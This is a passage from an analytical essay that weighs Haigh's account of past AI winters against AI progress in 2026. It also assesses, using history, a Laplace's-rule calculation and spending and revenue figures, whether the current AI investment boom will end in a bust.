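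OpenAI also says that GPT-6 Astra had helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics by the time of its release. Even Avena and colleagues, who doubt that models genuinely reason about probability, acknowledge surprising progress in advanced mathematics.

Haigh wrote that building text word by word works against new ideas and insights, but that judgement is now out of date. His doubt about "true intelligence" is harder to check because he does not define the term. He quotes the computer scientist Larry Tesler's remark that intelligence is whatever machines have not done yet, a standard no machine could ever meet. But he can no longer support his doubt by saying that models only repeat answers to familiar problems.

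Gary Marcus, another critic Haigh cites, called GPT-6 Astra impressive. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) pointed to a finding that the model writes compact symbolic descriptions of unfamiliar test environments and works from them, though he cautioned that nobody knows how robust this ability is. The ability makes the distinction in Haigh's table between symbolic AI and neural networks less clear. The economic difference remains, because no specialist has to write or maintain the descriptions.

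Haigh also wrote that language models had so far proved useful mostly as aids to programming. This no longer holds either. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that the model set a record in mathematics while trailing a rival at programming. OpenAI gives it 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, at about 40 minutes per task. Still, test scores can exaggerate how useful a model is at work. When Epoch AI tried six leading models on real tasks from its own office, none met its standard for an employee, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

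Haigh's remark that few if any companies had shown major savings from generative AI has held up better. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that AI's impact is very uneven across the economy and that many tasks are not worth the price of a top model. This is an analyst's judgement rather than an audit of companies' savings, on which good evidence remains scarce. Even a large reported saving would prove little about the industry as a whole, since DEC reported large savings from XCON and the expert system companies still went out of business.

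Haigh wrote that "truly autonomous" cars "remain elusive". Waymo's driverless taxis are now an ordinary service in several American cities, but a car that can drive itself anywhere is still elusive.

Haigh's history does not depend on any of these judgements, because his account of the 1970s and 1980s is based on memberships, budgets and the fate of particular products. Recent progress strengthens the contrast in his table by adding to the evidence that neural networks are general and practical. His explanation of the present boom depends more on these judgements. He wrote that investors were acting on faith that ever larger language models would lead to human-level AI, and not on proven savings. The savings are still mostly unproven, but there is now more evidence for that faith than he acknowledged.

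## Can past winters tell us whether this boom will collapse?

Talk of an AI winter revived in the autumn of 2025. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Is there an AI Winter coming?*, the most likely trigger was an MIT study claiming that 95% of organizations saw no measurable return on their investment in generative AI. Disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 also contributed, and soon the Bank of England and the International Monetary Fund were warning of a bubble. Sceptics and enthusiasts have both argued from history since then, often citing different precedents.

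### The sceptics' case

The most careful argument from AI's past is Senator's paper for the 2026 AAAI conference, which distinguishes three ways a boom can end. In "disillusionment", the technology falls short of inflated expectations. Research money dries up, companies shut their pilot projects, and researchers take the term AI out of their proposals. Senator thinks this happened to expert systems. In "realism", the bubble deflates slowly as people learn what the technology can and cannot do, and the technology becomes one component of larger systems. In "explosion", the boom proves justified and the technology transforms the world, as the internet did after the hype of the late 1990s.

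Senator rules out none of these for language models. He expects a slow deflation that leaves them as "just another tool", which he says he thinks and hopes is far more likely than the extremes. This mixes a forecast with a wish, and he gives no probabilities.

His evidence is that the two booms resemble each other. Both depended on specialised hardware, and in both a single technique came to dominate research. At the first AAAI conference, in 1980, eight paper titles contained "expert" or "expert system". Papers with language models in their titles rose from one at the 2022 conference to 264 in 2025. Senator also recalls that expert systems often handled only a small part of a professional's job. For example, a program that diagnosed illness did little for doctors, because they spend most of their time on other things.

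This last point is the most useful for a forecast because people can check for the same cause of failure again. If language models speed up only small parts of most jobs, they could disappoint their buyers in the same way. Senator wrote before the models of 2026, which can do much longer pieces of work, so the resemblance is weaker now.

Senator accepts the two-winter account and dates the first winter from the mid-1970s to 1980. But he draws his lessons almost entirely from expert systems, whose collapse Haigh also accepts, so Senator's argument barely depends on the first winter.

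Other sceptics compare AI with financial manias, and their arguments don't depend on past AI winters. Labia (2026), in *Take shelter! The wave of AI mania is about to break*, points to record borrowing, soaring valuations and "circular earnings" (sales between companies that also finance one another). Storm, in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI*, argues that the data center boom is a bubble that will be costly for society when it pops.

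### The enthusiasts' case

Enthusiasts can argue from the AI winters that sponsors gave up on good ideas too early, and that people who doubt AI today are repeating the mistake. Brian Hicks (2026) argues this way about the internet in *The Internet Build-Out*, an article for an investment newsletter. He says critics saw a bubble while America was building the digital economy. But America was building it during a bubble, and the critics were right about share prices, even if some of them were wrong about the technology.

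Haigh's history gives this argument only limited support. AI's leaders had rejected neural networks well before the winter, and work on them advanced during it, so they are a poor example of an idea that a winter starved, though they look like the obvious one. Better examples are DARPA's decision to drop speech research after a program had roughly met its goals, and Britain's retreat from AI in the 1970s. But the companies that stopped buying expert systems because the upkeep cost too much were not making a mistake. The examples are also biased, because people remember the neglected ideas that later worked and forget those that deserved neglect.

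The other argument for optimism is that AI now has paying customers. In *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, Warren and Gildea (2026) cautiously argue that companies in past busts built ahead of paying customers, and that AI companies so far have not. They do not conclude that the danger is over, and the 1980s would not support that conclusion, because expert systems had paying customers too. Today's revenue is far larger and comes from many more customers, so it is stronger evidence of demand, but it does not show that revenue will cover what companies are spending.

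### How much can two booms prove?

A simple calculation shows how little the count of winters can settle. It is an illustration, and Haigh offers nothing like it. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating the chance of an event from a short record. It assumes at the outset that every possible underlying rate, from 0% to 100%, is equally likely. After *b* busts in *n* booms, the estimated chance that the next boom will end in a bust is:

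(*b* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

The table applies the rule to four ways of counting AI's past. Under the same assumption, the true rate has a 95% chance of falling within the range in the last column.

| Count | Busts | Booms | Chance of a bust next time | Range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No history at all | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 3% to 98% |
| Two booms, only the later one with a bust | 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 9% to 91% |
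| One long boom that ended in the late 1980s | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 16% to 99% |
| Two-winter account | 2 | 2 | 3/4 | 29% to 99% |

Removing the first winter lowers the estimate from 75% to 50%, which is where a forecaster with no history would start. The ranges around the two estimates are so wide that they mostly overlap. It is unclear which row fits Haigh's history. If AI grew steadily through the 1970s, the 1960s and 1980s may belong to one long boom, which would make the estimate 67%.

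The rule also assumes that every boom has the same chance of ending in a bust. A forecaster who doubts this can give the old booms less weight. If the technology and its customers have changed so much that each old boom carries only a tenth of the information a true repeat would, the two-winter account supplies 0.2 busts in 0.2 booms, and the estimate falls from 75% to about 55%. If only one of the two booms ended in a bust, the estimate is 50% whatever the weight. The dispute about the 1970s therefore shifts the estimate by only about 5 percentage points at this reduced weight, compared with 25 if the old booms count in full.

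Haigh's comparison of old and new AI matters more for forecasting than his correction of the count of past winters. Language models avoid the upkeep costs that helped cause expert systems to fail, so a forecaster who still expects a bust needs to name a cause that could recur, such as spending that exceeds revenue. The count also doesn't show when a bust would come, and "bust" has so far referred to several different events.

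### Three things called collapse

Nerlich (2025), in *AI winter and AI bubble*, notes that observers have asked whether people mean a bubble in AI technology or in AI markets. A technology can fail, its investors can lose money, or its researchers can lose their grants, and any of these can happen without the others.

AI researchers in Britain lost government support in the 1970s, when investors had hardly any AI industry to lose money on. When the expert systems market collapsed, investors lost money while federal spending on AI was still rising, and some of the technology survived inside other software. The internet worked, but shareholders still lost heavily in 2000. Senator still counts the internet as an explosion because his three endings mainly describe what happens to the technology.

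Investors' losses may be more likely to lead to research cuts in the present boom. In his February 2025 column for Communications of the ACM, Haigh observes that IBM and Bell Labs once supported basic research in groups much like university departments, whereas most leading technology companies now pay only for work connected to possible products. Senator adds that researchers have moved from universities to industry. In the late 1980s, public money supported the field for a while after investors left. A similar withdrawal by investors today would directly reduce the budgets that pay for much of the research.

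Research could also lose its funding even while the technology works. Senator describes a race in which companies deploy systems before they understand the risks and cause a disaster that kills people or loses a great deal of money. He expects governments would respond with overly broad regulation and funding for both research and applications would disappear. None of the earlier slumps began this way, so we cannot use them to judge how likely it is.

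### Do investors always lose?

Haigh firmly predicts only one of these outcomes. He writes that even if generative AI lives up to the hype, investors "will surely be disappointed", because history suggests that investors in the hottest areas always are.

Haigh gives two examples. Railroads transformed the United States in the second half of the nineteenth century, but overexcited European investors paid for far too many of them, and J.P. Morgan built his fortune in the 1880s by buying struggling railroad companies cheaply and merging them. In March 2000 Cisco, which makes networking equipment, briefly became the world's most valuable company. When Haigh wrote, it was no longer among the top 50, although its sales and profits were higher than in 2000. Cisco is the more informative example because its shareholders lost money by paying too much for a company that did well.

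Writers on finance have found the same pattern elsewhere. Advance's *The AI bubble with four clocks out of sync* describes Britain's Railway Mania, in which an index of railway shares doubled between 1843 and 1845 and ended the decade about 65% below its peak. The lines were still there after many of the original owners had gone. Kedrosky (2026), in *Framing the AI Moment, and What We Got Wrong*, extends the comparison to canals, electrification and fiber-optic cable, which all attracted more money than was justified but often proved useful later.

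These cases support "often" but not "always". The writers chose them knowing how they ended, and a list of famous crashes leaves out the booms that paid off. Oracle's success with relational databases is a possible exception from Haigh's own history. The claim also predicts nothing if "hottest" means "priced above anything the business could earn", because investors in such areas lose by definition.

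Results also depend on when people buy. Haigh notes that Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI models run on, became the world's most valuable company in June 2024. Anyone who took that as a signal to sell would have sold too early, because in July 2025 Nvidia became the first company valued at $4 trillion. Its share price rose 16-fold in the three years to October 2025.

Sceptics have misjudged the timing before. In about mid-2024, Widder and Hicks drew on the history of technology hype to argue in *Watching the Generative AI Hype Bubble Deflate* that the bubble was already slowly deflating. Investment has grown enormously since then. Cates, an economist at Haver Analytics, thinks that parts of AI are almost certainly in a bubble, but that bubbles around transformative technologies often last longer than sceptics expect.

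Haigh thinks old AI is a poor guide to new AI because the technology, funding and uses differ, yet he compares the current boom to railroads, which differ from AI even more. He could reply that he is comparing investors' behaviour, which requires only that many people rush to finance something new before anyone knows what it will earn. That is a fair defence, but railroads and Cisco still offer no evidence about whether language models will keep improving or whether research funding will dry up.

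An AI bust might also leave the public with less than the railway and cable busts did. Railway track and buried cable stayed useful for decades after their first owners had lost their money, but much of today's spending goes on chips that become outdated within years.

### A larger sample of booms

A longer list of cases would be better evidence than two famous examples. Gildea studied nearly 800 technologies over three centuries and identified about 200 booms that needed a physical buildout. Three in four ended in a bust, including those in British bicycle making in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s. In the busts, share prices fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak.

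This happens to match the 75% that Laplace's rule gives for the two-winter account, but it rests on far more cases. If about 150 of 200 booms ended in a bust, the same method gives a range of roughly 69% to 81% for the true rate. That range is too narrow because the booms were not independent, since a single financial crisis can end several at once.

How Gildea chose the cases matters even more, but Warren and Gildea's summary gives only the totals, not the rules for including a technology or for deciding what counted as a boom or a bust. Historians tend to write about spectacular failures, and people may not call a steady, profitable expansion a boom. Either habit would make busts look more common than they are. The figure is therefore a reasonable starting point for thinking about investors' losses, but not a measured probability of an AI bust.

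Even taken at face value, it contradicts Haigh's "always", since about 50 of the booms did not end in a bust. An investor's result also depends on when they bought. If Nvidia's shares had fallen by the median 58% from their October 2025 price, someone who bought at that price would have lost more than half their money, while someone who bought three years earlier would still have had almost seven times their original investment.

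### Can revenue keep up with the spending?

Stanciuc (2026), in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*, reports Bloomberg's count of spending commitments by five companies building data centers: Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. About $1.3 trillion is for leases that have yet to begin, some of them for 30 years, and $1.9 trillion is for other orders. The companies report these figures in different ways, and some of the money is not for data centers, such as Amazon's deals for content. So not all of the total is for AI or due soon. But the spending has already pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more on operations and investment than they take in.

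In Fortune (2026), the historian Liaquat Ahamed cites projections that the largest technology companies, the model developers and other start-ups will spend $800 billion to $1 trillion a year, or 2% to 3% of American GDP. He compares this with the railroad boom that ended in the crash of 1873. The projected spending is a smaller share of the economy than investment during Britain's Railway Mania, which reached about 7% of national income.

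The damage from a bust would depend heavily on how much of the boom was financed by debt. Borrowers who can't repay pass their losses on to lenders, which can spread the damage through the economy. Janeway (2025) points out that relatively little borrowing financed the technology bubble of the late 1990s and that ordinary monetary policy contained the harm. Warren and Gildea find that the present buildout, like earlier ones that ended in busts, is financed by outside money, much of it debt.

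They find the present boom stronger in terms of revenue. They estimate that AI infrastructure revenue covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centers now in service. But to pay for the data centers that companies have committed to for the next two years, revenue would have to grow by 64% a year, to almost 2.7 times its current level. Companies can still cancel undelivered chip orders, so some of the expected cost may never arise.

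The source of the revenue also matters. If it includes what AI developers pay for computing, some of it is investors' money passing through companies that lose money themselves. OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). Labia's complaint about circular earnings concerns this kind of dependence.

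OpenAI's sales have also stopped growing for now. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, the same as two months earlier and 20% below what the company had hoped for. Growth of 64% a year would have added about $4 billion in those two months. Annualized revenue is partly a projection, because OpenAI combines income from current subscriptions with an estimate of a year's usage based on recent data.

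But two flat months at one company are weak evidence of a general slowdown. OpenAI's revenue had grown by 50% between the second and third quarters. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) links the later stall to a single product. Some customers may have gone to Anthropic, which dominates sales to businesses. In November Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest stock market launch in history, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, so investors had not yet turned away from AI as a whole.
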